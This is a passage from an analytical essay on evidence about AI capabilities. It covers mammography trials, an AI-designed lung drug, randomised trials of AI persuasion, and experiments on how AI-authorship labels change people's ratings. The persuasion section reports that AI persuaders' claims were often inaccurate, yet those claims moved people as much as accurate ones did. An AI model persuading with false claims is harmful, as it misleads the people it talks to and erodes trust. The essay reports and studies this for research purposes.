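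Waiting also has a drawback, because the best evidence in the field now concerns a program that is about five years old. MASAI enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and Hall identifies the software as version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara. In 2026, AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results.

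### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hospitals kept training radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year. Vacancies were also at a record high, even though regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

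The four tests apply to Hinton as much as to any sceptic. His original claim about radiologists was not limited to reading images, so he narrowed it after it had failed. The narrower claim also wouldn't have supported his advice to stop training radiologists, because they also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss findings with other doctors and carry out procedures.

But full employment among radiologists is weak evidence that AI reads scans badly. A hospital may keep its radiologists because the law requires a doctor's signature, or because cheaper reading leads doctors to order more scans. We need comparisons like MASAI to judge Hinton's claim about AI's ability. In MASAI, AI took over much of the second reader's work within about six years of his forecast, though at least one radiologist still looked at every image. Hinton was right that AI would become useful for reading scans,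 but badly wrong about its effect on the profession.

### Rentosertib

Drugs must pass the most stages of testing. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks, TNIK, and to design the molecule.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Zuojun Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported the first randomised test of whether the drug might help patients. The researchers assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients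 on the highest daily dose, taken once a day, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

That is promising, because lung capacity normally declines in this disease. But the groups were tiny, and the plausible ranges for the change were wide enough to overlap, from a gain of 11 to 186 millilitres with the drug and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 with the placebo. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that patients live with for years.

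Promising drugs for this disease have failed before. Pamrevlumab, an antibody developed without any claimed use of AI, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a trial of 103 patients but failed in a larger trial in 2023. Asking rentosertib to pass a larger trial therefore holds it to the same standard as human-designed drugs. But it is wrong to say that AI has never produced a drug worth testing in patients, because rentosertib already qualifies as one.

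A successful large trial would matter greatly to patients, but it would show less about AI. Ordinary methods also produce drugs that work, so one success wouldn't show whether AI makes success more likely. Insilico says it went from choosing the target to having a candidate drug in about 18 months, which is fast. But researchers need to compare the failure rates of many AI-designed drugs with those of other drugs that entered trials at the same time to find out whether AI improves drug development as a whole.

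## Trials of AI persuasion and how their results are read

Researchers can test persuasion with the same randomised design used for drugs, and get a first result within minutes. Participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. Some, chosen at random, then talk to an AI system instructed to change their minds, while a control group talks to an AI about an unrelated topic. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Researchers can add a group that talks to human persuaders, to test whether AI does better than people. They can also ask participants to rate the statement again months later, to see whether the change lasted.

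The result is a difference between averages, in percentage points. If both groups start at 40, and the treated group ends at 52 and the control group at 42, the effect is 10 points. That figure could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

### Conspiracy beliefs

The current line of trials began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which tested beliefs that many psychologists thought facts could hardly change. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. The participants knew they were talking to an AI.

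Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Two months after the first experiment, the effect had not measurably shrunk. Earlier attempts to weaken conspiracy beliefs had mostly done much less. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a review of these attempts, found that their effects were mostly small and that about half relied on priming, which means putting people in a certain frame of mind beforehand.

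In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, called the study an important step forward but pointed out that most participants still believed the theory. He was right, since only 27 per cent of the treated group in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the belief scale. But only 2 per cent of the control group did, so the conversation led about a quarter of the believers to at least doubt the theory.

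Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice from the publisher of *Science*, later reported that the study's team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original article. The average reduction is still about 20 per cent of people's initial belief, though the more exact figures above come from the original article and may change slightly. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. It was reasonable to trust the finding less when the errors came to light, but the corrected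 data and the reported replications make it reasonable to trust it again.

### From ordinary people to debate champions

Costello and colleagues did not compare AI with human persuaders. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some human and AI opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 per cent of the time.

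The study also reported this result as an 81.2 per cent increase in the odds of greater agreement. That sounds more dramatic, but odds of 1.812 to 1 are the same as a probability of 64.4 per cent. Neither figure is the share of people whom GPT-4 persuaded. The plausible range for the increase in odds was wide, from 26 to 161 per cent.

Without personal details, GPT-4 did not clearly beat people. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review that covered an early version of the study, took this to suggest that personal details were crucial. But even if GPT-4 clearly beats people only when it has personal details, the difference between its results with and without them may not be clear. In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Salvi and colleagues recalculated the direct comparison between these two conditions and found that the difference was not statistically significant.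 Much larger trials have since found that personal details add little.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues assigned 76,977 British adults to conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Using participants' personal details to tailor the arguments increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average. The trials had no human persuaders, but the researchers predicted that AI could be more persuasive than "even elite human persuaders" because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly.

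A year later, much of the same team tested the prediction in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared several leading models with five groups of human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or an AI.

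| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It may have helped slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance. No individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

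The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore also tested AI systems that had to write at about the debaters' length and speed. These systems did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

Speed seems to explain most of AI's lead, but a system that ties with coached debate champions when it has to write like them is still an expert persuader. Dismissing the lead as mere typing speed, much as commentators dismissed Deep Blue's search, would overlook this. A better criticism is that the rules slowed the human persuaders. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign worker can paste in prepared paragraphs, so AI's lead in practice may be smaller.

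The standard of comparison rose quickly over these years. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, early systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and one that debated professionals could not match them. Later trials compared AI with ordinary people, and finally with experts. The researchers raised the standard themselves, which is good practice because they said beforehand what each comparison was for and registered their plans.

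It is harder to say whether sceptics changed their standards after seeing the results. Worry about "superhuman persuasion" was common enough by 2025 that *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), which describes an AI system for competitive debating, cites several articles with that phrase in their titles. But the people using the phrase were mostly warning about AI, and no prominent critic seems to have said in advance that beating debate champions would count as a major result, so a critic who calls it minor today hasn't clearly abandoned an earlier standard. However, someone who dismissed the earlier trials because the human opponents were amateurs should now rate AI persuasion higher.

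### Facts and mere claims

Some people may find these results less significant, or at least less alarming, if the AI systems persuade with facts rather than manipulation. The trials support part of this view. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling the models to provide information had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Techniques that human persuaders use, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, were less effective than the simple instruction.

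Conversations with more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive. In the 2026 trials, AI systems averaged about 37 claims per conversation, or about 12 when they had to write like people. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation, and the limits on the AI systems made their writing slower and shorter as well as reducing their claims, so we cannot be sure that the number of claims caused the difference.

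But many of the claims were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the 2026 trials, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it wrote was false.

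Telling one model to invent information made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. So it is more accurate to say that AI persuades with claims than with facts, since the claims may be false. This is a good reason to worry less about secret psychological tricks, but not a reason to call the effect small. Competitive debaters also train to produce many facts quickly, and people don't usually think this makes them poor persuaders.

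Talking to a chatbot also seems to reduce belief in conspiracy theories more than reading a list of facts does. After the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump in 2024, researchers tested a chatbot on people who already believed conspiracy theories about the attempt. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that the chatbot reduced belief compared with control groups that read a fact sheet or discussed something irrelevant. After a second attempt two months later, people who had talked to the chatbot were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. The chatbot's facts about the first attempt could not have settled what happened in the second, but the researchers' analysis of the language suggests that it had encouraged critical thinking and caution, which would explain why the benefit carried over.

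### Whether a few points is small

An effect of 13 points on a 100-point scale may look small to someone who thinks of persuasion as converting people, but it looks larger when compared with the effects of other persuaders. Canvassers in the 2026 trials had an effect of about 7 points on the same questions. In the 2025 trials, a 200-word message written by AI also appears to have had an effect of about 7 points, since a conversation with the same model had an effect 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, larger.

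Political advertising usually persuades people less than AI did in these trials. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a set of 59 randomised experiments which found that its effects were small, whatever the message, sender or audience. Those experiments are not directly comparable with the trials, because voters often have firmer opinions of candidates than of policies they have seldom thought about. But *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes other experiments in which talking to an AI advocate shifted people's preferences between candidates more than video advertisements typically do.

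Averages also don't show how many people switched sides. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of these people would have given a different answer anyway, because survey answers are never perfectly stable. That should affect all the groups about equally, so the difference between the AI and the human persuaders is more informative than the 48 per cent.

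Participants give up nothing by moving a slider, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion with real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI by about 21 pence.

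This result counters the objection that AI can change only opinions. The attitude trials alone could not have shown this, because earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than setting up a monthly payment, and the canvassers normally work face to face, so we can't tell from the trial whether AI would do better than them on a doorstep.

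### How quickly the effects fade

The case for calling the political effects minor became much stronger in September 2026, when the researchers asked participants about the same policies again after five to ten months. About two thirds of the participants in the attitude trials responded. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

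Anyone who treated the immediate effect as lasting should lower their estimate of the lasting effect by about 85 per cent. But human persuasion fades too, and the AI's effect was still detectable when the human effect was not. A critic who dismisses AI persuasion because it fades should also think that canvassers and debaters accomplish very little.

In other trials, the effect faded more slowly. About 40 per cent of it remained after a month in the 2025 political trials, and the conspiracy study found no significant fading after two months. These studies used different models, topics and intervals, so we can't combine their results into a single curve of how the effect fades. The difference may arise because a person who learns why their main evidence is false has little reason to rely on it again, while people keep hearing new arguments about policy from others.

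How much fading matters also depends on what the persuader wants. When the researchers gave the charity participants a new pound about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much the participants donated, but the charity still had the first donations. Similarly, a campaign that reaches people the day before a vote needs the effect to last only one day.

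### A million people

To see what the effects could mean for a population, imagine a million people who will answer yes or no to a policy question. Suppose that some of them each have one conversation with a persuasive AI and respond like the trial participants, and that nobody argues for the other side. Suppose also that every point of average effect moves one person in a hundred from no to yes. This last assumption is crude, because the true number depends on how many people are close to the midpoint.

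| Share of the million reached | People reached | Changed answers immediately (12.9 points) | Changed answers months later (1.9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,290 | 190 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 12,900 | 1,900 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 64,500 | 9,500 |

The later effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the long-term estimate at 10 per cent reach runs from 400 to 3,300 people. Reach matters even more, because raising it from 1 to 50 per cent multiplies the result by 50, and no plausible improvement in the AI's arguments could do that.

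The example also helps answer the objection that elections have not visibly changed. At 1 per cent reach, 190 lasting changes in a million would alter the result by a few hundredths of a percentage point, far too little for an opinion poll to detect. As long as few people have such conversations, we would expect no visible change whether AI is very persuasive or only moderately so. The lack of visible change is therefore weak evidence about how persuasive AI is, with a likelihood ratio, in the terms of Bayes' rule, close to 1.

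The objection does work against a different claim, that AI persuasion is already transforming politics. Anyone who claims this needs evidence that the conversations are common as well as effective. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to exchange texts with voters, but this doesn't show how many people reply. If opposing campaigns use equally good systems, their effects may also partly cancel out.

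### Persuasion outside a paid survey

Both teams of political researchers accept that paying participants for their attention is an important limitation. The participants had signed up for a study and expected to read what their partner wrote, whereas people ignore most political messages in ordinary life. However, participants in the 2025 study could collect their fee after two exchanges and still continued for seven on average. This suggests that the conversations held their interest once they had begun, but not that many people would begin one without payment.

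The limit on attention is a reason to expect much smaller effects in the population than in the trials. It applies to the human persuaders too, so it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that AI did better than they did under the same conditions.

The persuaders in the trials were also strangers to the participants. A friend or a family doctor may be more persuasive than any stranger, and the trials didn't test whether AI could compete with them. Experienced salespeople and politicians might also do better than the debaters did. Participants in the 2026 trials didn't know which partners were AI, but this may matter less than expected. The AI in the conspiracy study persuaded people who knew it was AI, and research has not found that labelling political messages as AI-made weakens them.

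Other conditions in daily life could make AI more influential than the trials suggest. Many people talk to the same chatbot every day, while the trials measured the effect of one conversation on each issue. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might learn to ignore the arguments. Nobody has yet tested this over months with the decisions that matter most, such as voting or making large donations.

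A field experiment could answer some of these questions. A campaign could offer AI conversations to a random half of the voters on its list and later survey both halves, including people who never replied to the offer. The difference between the halves would measure how much the offer persuades voters on average when most of them ignore it.

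## Experiments that change only the stated author

In the trials that compared AI with expert persuaders, participants read messages from different authors without knowing which authors were AI. Label experiments instead give everyone the same text and vary only the stated author. Researchers assign the labels at random, so the groups are alike on average in taste, mood and knowledge.

A gap between the groups' ratings is not the same as discounting, because each participant usually sees one label and gives one rating, and so doesn't go back on an earlier standard. The gap also doesn't show whether the AI label lowered the ratings or the human label raised them. Finding out requires a third group that sees no label, which many experiments lack.

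### Stories and poems

The largest set of label experiments concerns creative writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) reported 16 of them with 27,491 participants. They preregistered all 16, recording their plans before collecting the data. In a typical experiment, Americans recruited online read a poem or story by ChatGPT. The researchers named the author as either ChatGPT or "a participant in a prior study", and participants then rated the text for qualities such as creativity and enjoyment.

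The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A trade-magazine summary, *The authenticity penalty*, adds that the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments and had a standardised size of 0.24, or about a quarter of the typical spread between readers. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the one who saw the human label would give the higher rating about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label had no effect.

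The penalty is therefore small, but the researchers could not get rid of it. They varied whether a text was in the first or third person, whether it was poetry or prose, and whether its mood was happy or sad. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people, but not when they repeated the test. Asking readers to judge a text's coherence instead of its artistry made no difference. Some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, which raised their opinion of AI but did not reduce the penalty. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment and had no clear effect in the next two.

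In the last experiment, the researchers used prizewinning short stories written by people, so the quality of ChatGPT's writing could not have affected the result. Readers who thought a person had written a story with AI marked it down almost exactly as much as readers who thought AI had written it alone.

Raj and his colleagues think the AI label lowers ratings mainly by reducing *perceived authenticity*, or how genuine a work seems to the reader. When they combined the experiments that measured authenticity, the label lowered ratings by 0.327 points. About nine tenths of that drop was associated with lower authenticity scores, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero.

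The evidence that beliefs about authenticity explain the penalty is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself. The researchers could randomly assign the labels but not these beliefs, and readers may call a story less authentic because they enjoy it less. In several of the experiments, other measures, including how much effort readers thought the author had made, explained the penalty about as well.

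The penalty may also depend on when a study was run and who took part. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), the first version of their work, the same three researchers found no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), which analysed 990 evaluations of various kinds of writing, reports that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use. Raj and his colleagues found no consistent difference of this kind among their participants.

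Raj cautions that the study "does not speak to the quality" of AI-generated work, as quoted in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026).

### Campaign slogans in two countries

People who pay for art or read for pleasure may care more about who made the work than people with a practical task do. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, therefore tested slogans for a public health campaign. They told nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people that many people drink too little water, and asked them to help choose a slogan. Participants rated the same three slogans, but were told that they came either from "a marketing professional" or from AI-powered marketing software.

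The researchers measured four things that are easily confused. They asked participants how meaningful the task of rating slogans felt, before and after doing it. They measured voluntary effort by inviting participants to add a slogan of their own. They also asked how much participants trusted the stated author to write a good slogan, and how good the three slogans were. The table gives the effect of the AI label on each measure, with "unclear" marking differences that could easily be due to chance.

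| Outcome | United States | Netherlands | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in meaning of the task (scale of 1 to 7) | −0.10 (unclear) | −0.07 (unclear) | −0.09 |
| Share offering their own slogan (percentage points) | −0.5 (unclear) | −4.4 | −3.4 |
| Trust in the author to be creative (1 to 5) | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Rated creativity of the slogans (1 to 5) | −0.06 (unclear) | −0.11 | −0.09 |
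| Rated persuasiveness of the slogans (1 to 5) | −0.09 (unclear) | −0.08 | −0.09 |

The effect on meaning is the least secure. It is statistically significant when the researchers compare each person's change, but not when they compare final ratings after adjusting for the earlier ones. The effect on effort is larger in practical terms, because only about 26 per cent of participants offered a slogan, and a fall of 3.4 percentage points is 13 per cent of that. This effect comes mainly from the Dutch sample, but the difference between the two countries could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the label discourages Dutch people but not Americans.

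In standardised terms, trust in the author fell by 0.37, while ratings of the slogans fell by only 0.11. Participants doubted that AI could write a good slogan, but they were much less negative when rating the slogans themselves. If scientists behave similarly, their general opinion of AI will be a poor guide to how they rate a particular result they have examined.

People's stated opinions of a text can also differ from how they act. Nikolova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025), in which 654 Americans read the opening of a story by GPT-4. Those who thought ChatGPT had written it rated it less authentic and less creative than the other readers did, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to find out how it ended.

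### Medical advice

Patients have more at stake than readers of short stories, and may care more about whether an expert is answering them. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two preregistered studies with 2,280 participants. Everyone saw the same exchanges, in which patients asked for medical advice and received an answer. The stated source of the answer was a human physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI.

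Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic under both labels that mentioned AI, and were less willing to follow it. In Google's study of AMIE, the actors playing patients did not know which doctor was the chatbot. Real patients would usually know, so they might rate the same conversation lower.

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) proposed *uniqueness neglect* as an explanation for such reluctance in medicine. This is people's worry that a machine will treat them as an average case and overlook what is unusual about them. In most of their studies, people chose between providers of care or priced them, instead of rating identical advice. People were less likely to use an automated provider and would pay less for it.

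Several results fit the explanation well. Resistance was stronger among people who thought of themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when Longoni and colleagues described the AI's care as personalised, and when participants chose for somebody else. It also disappeared when AI only supported a doctor's decision, which is hard to reconcile with the penalty Reis and colleagues found for a physician working with AI. The wording may explain the difference, since a doctor who makes the decision is clearly in charge, whereas "human + AI" doesn't specify who is.

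Two critics reanalysed the 2019 data and found that the preference for a human held only when both providers had equally good records. When people knew that the AI performed better, they clearly preferred it. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. In their view, resistance is one consideration alongside others, such as cost and performance, and a good enough record can outweigh it.

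The content of the advice may also matter more than its source. In a preregistered experiment, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found advice from a nurse more credible than the same advice from AI. But whether the advice matched their expectations had a larger effect, and they found counterintuitive advice less credible whoever gave it.

### Political messages and pictures

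The clearest case in which the label made little difference is a study of political messages, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). Each of 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another was told that a human policy expert did, and a third saw no label.

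On average, the messages moved people's support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance, and there was no measurable difference between the AI label and no label. Ratings of the messages' accuracy didn't differ clearly either. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that about 92 per cent of participants believed the label, so they had not simply ignored it.

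The study can't rule out that the AI label makes a message slightly less persuasive. Compared with the human label, its plausible effect ranges from 2.9 points less persuasion to 0.8 points more, so it could reduce an AI message's effect by almost a third. Older participants reacted more negatively to AI authorship than to human authorship. Gallegos and colleagues also chose issues on which few people had firm views, and instructed the model to use evidence and expert opinion. They expect a label would do more harm to a message that relied on personal stories.

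The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a controlled experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as written by AI, especially when compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. But a person may rate an argument as weak because it is labelled as AI-written and still be persuaded by it. Similarly, an observer could play down an AI result in public while privately changing her plans because of it.

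Labels on pictures have a clearer effect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which people who saw a warning on a post with an AI-generated image believed the post's main claim less than people who saw it without the warning. The standardised drops in belief were 0.21 and 0.25, about the same as the average penalty for creative writing.

This drop is easy to justify. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood because a camera had to be there to take it, but an image can be generated without a flood, so the label removes the reason for believing the claim. An argument about student athletes, by contrast, gives reasons that readers can weigh regardless of who wrote it. The size of a disclosure penalty doesn't show whether it is an error, because drops of the same size can be more or less justified.

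### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before ChatGPT existed, psychologists had already named two opposite reactions to machine judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced one of these terms, *algorithm aversion*, in 2015. In their experiments, people who watched a statistical model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, became less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even if they had seen the model do better. People seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

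Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from people. The preference weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Professional forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

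The results conflict partly because Dietvorst's participants had seen the machine fail and Logg's had not. Xin Qin and colleagues proposed a more general explanation in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies. They found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and don't feel that the task requires treating them as individuals. If either condition is missing, they tend to prefer the human. This fits both uniqueness neglect in medicine and the critics' finding that a better record makes people more willing to use medical AI, although a better record alone would not satisfy someone who wants personal attention.

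A proof or a protein structure doesn't need to be tailored to anyone's personality, so on this account how people receive AI research should depend mostly on whether they think AI is good at research. Those who think so should be inclined to accept its results, perhaps too readily. But most of these studies asked whose advice or service people would rather have, not how much a finished result matters. The professionals' behavior in Logg's experiments also suggests that experts may behave differently from the volunteers who supply most of the data.

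### Why a poem is different from a proof

A disclosure penalty isn't necessarily prejudice, even though only the label on the text changes. Participants don't know that other people are reading the same text under another label. They have to judge it with the information they have, and the author's identity can be informative in two ways.

The stated author can be a clue to quality. Suppose a reader thinks a story deserves 6 out of 10, but knows that her first impressions are unreliable, so she averages them with what she expects from the author. If she expects 5 from a person and 4 from ChatGPT, she will give the story 5.5 when it is labelled as a person's work and 5 when it is labelled as ChatGPT's. If her expectations are accurate, this habit will make her ratings better on average outside the laboratory, but it doesn't help in these experiments because the researchers assign the labels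 at random. Researchers also tend to choose good texts. In the German experiment *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, a nutritional scientist had screened every message for quality, and the researchers warn that a label might affect trust more when quality varies.

A clue like this should matter less as the reader becomes better able to judge the work itself. That may be why the AI label affected trust in the slogans' author much more than it affected ratings of the slogans. Once several independent programs have checked a formal proof, the author's identity should hardly affect anyone's confidence that the proof is correct. Before such a check, a mathematician can reasonably be more suspicious of an author with a record of convincing mistakes, whether person or machine.

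The author can also be part of what the reader values. Someone who reads a poem about the death of the poet's mother may take it as an account of what a real person went through. If no one went through it, the reader has lost something she cared about even though the words are the same, and a lower rating accurately reflects that loss. The same is true of a letter of condolence. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* found the steepest drops in social and interpersonal writing, where sincerity matters a lot.

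A proof doesn't report its author's experience, so who found it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, how long others had failed to prove it, or what follows from it. If mathematicians rated identical proofs 6 per cent less important when they were labelled as AI work, they would need a reason from outside the proof. They might have one if "important" included the chance to ask the author to explain the ideas, since a human author can often do that better.

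A person who wants to know when AI will transform research should care a great deal about who found a proof, because only a proof that AI found is direct evidence of what AI can do. For that person, the AI label can make the same proof much more significant.

### The lack of experiments on scientific findings

Few label experiments seem to use scientific findings or abstracts, and no well-known one tests how specialists rate the importance of a discovery. In most existing experiments, lay people rate how much they like, trust or agree with a short text written for a lay audience, so the penalty may be quite different when a biologist assesses an enzyme.

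Computer code comes closer, because a reader can check whether it works. For *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), researchers showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of Python code and said that another engineer had written it either with or without AI. The reviewers rated the engineer as less competent when they were told that he or she had used AI. That may be partly fair, because good code written with help is weaker evidence of the writer's own skill, but it doesn't show that the reviewers thought less of the code. A critic can likewise reasonably give a researcher less credit for a scientific result that AI produced, while considering the result just as important.

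A direct test would give specialists an unpublished finding in their own field, randomly name a human or an AI as its source, and ask separately whether the finding is correct, new, difficult and important. Famous results wouldn't work, because specialists already know who found them. If naming an AI lowered ratings as much as it does in creative writing, researchers would need about 270 specialists in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and many fields don't have 540 people who could judge the work. Researchers could pool specialists from several fields, using a different finding for each field.

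Until someone does this, the results from creative writing give only a rough idea of how large the effect might be. A penalty of 6 per cent would lower a rating of 8 out of 10 to about 7.5. Even if scientists applied the same penalty, it would be far too small to explain why one expert calls a result historic and another calls it trivial.

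## Experiments on why people discount

Label experiments are better at showing how much people discount AI work than why they do it. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, but the evidence comes mostly from experiments on art, history and consumer choices. A mechanism can therefore be real and still have little to do with how a biologist rates an enzyme.

### Defending what makes people human

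People who like to think of humans as unique may feel threatened when a machine matches a human ability, and may respond by deciding that the ability was never very important. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University began to suspect this when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes Santoro recalling that people "often seemed defensive" and kept turning to what AI could not yet do.

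Their paper *The AI Effect* (2023) reports five studies with 5,111 participants. It uses the familiar phrase in a new sense, to mean that people who have just read about AI put more weight on the human traits AI lacks.

Santoro and Monin classed ten attributes as shared with AI, including using logic, doing computations and using language, and ten as distinctively human, including having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. They then surveyed 200 people, who saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large gap on the distinctively human ones.

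In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who read about AI gave distinctively human attributes higher ratings. With about 400 people in each group, an experiment can usually detect a difference as small as about a fifth of the typical spread between people, so the effect could be statistically significant without being large. Santoro and Monin also tested whether participants were only guessing what the researchers wanted, and found that merely mentioning progress in AI was enough to produce the effect.

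Santoro and Monin also predicted that people who read about AI would play down the attributes humans share with it, but they report in a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that this did not happen. People who had read about AI thought logic just as essential to being human as people who had not. This failed prediction matters more for research results than the successful one, because a proof requires logic and computation. Someone who responds to an AI proof by saying that machines still cannot love may be showing the effect Santoro and Monin found, but she may rate the proof as highly as she would have otherwise.

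Their participants never rated an achievement. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) comes closer, because its participants judged works of art. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, people liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as made by AI, and found it less creative and less awe-inspiring. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

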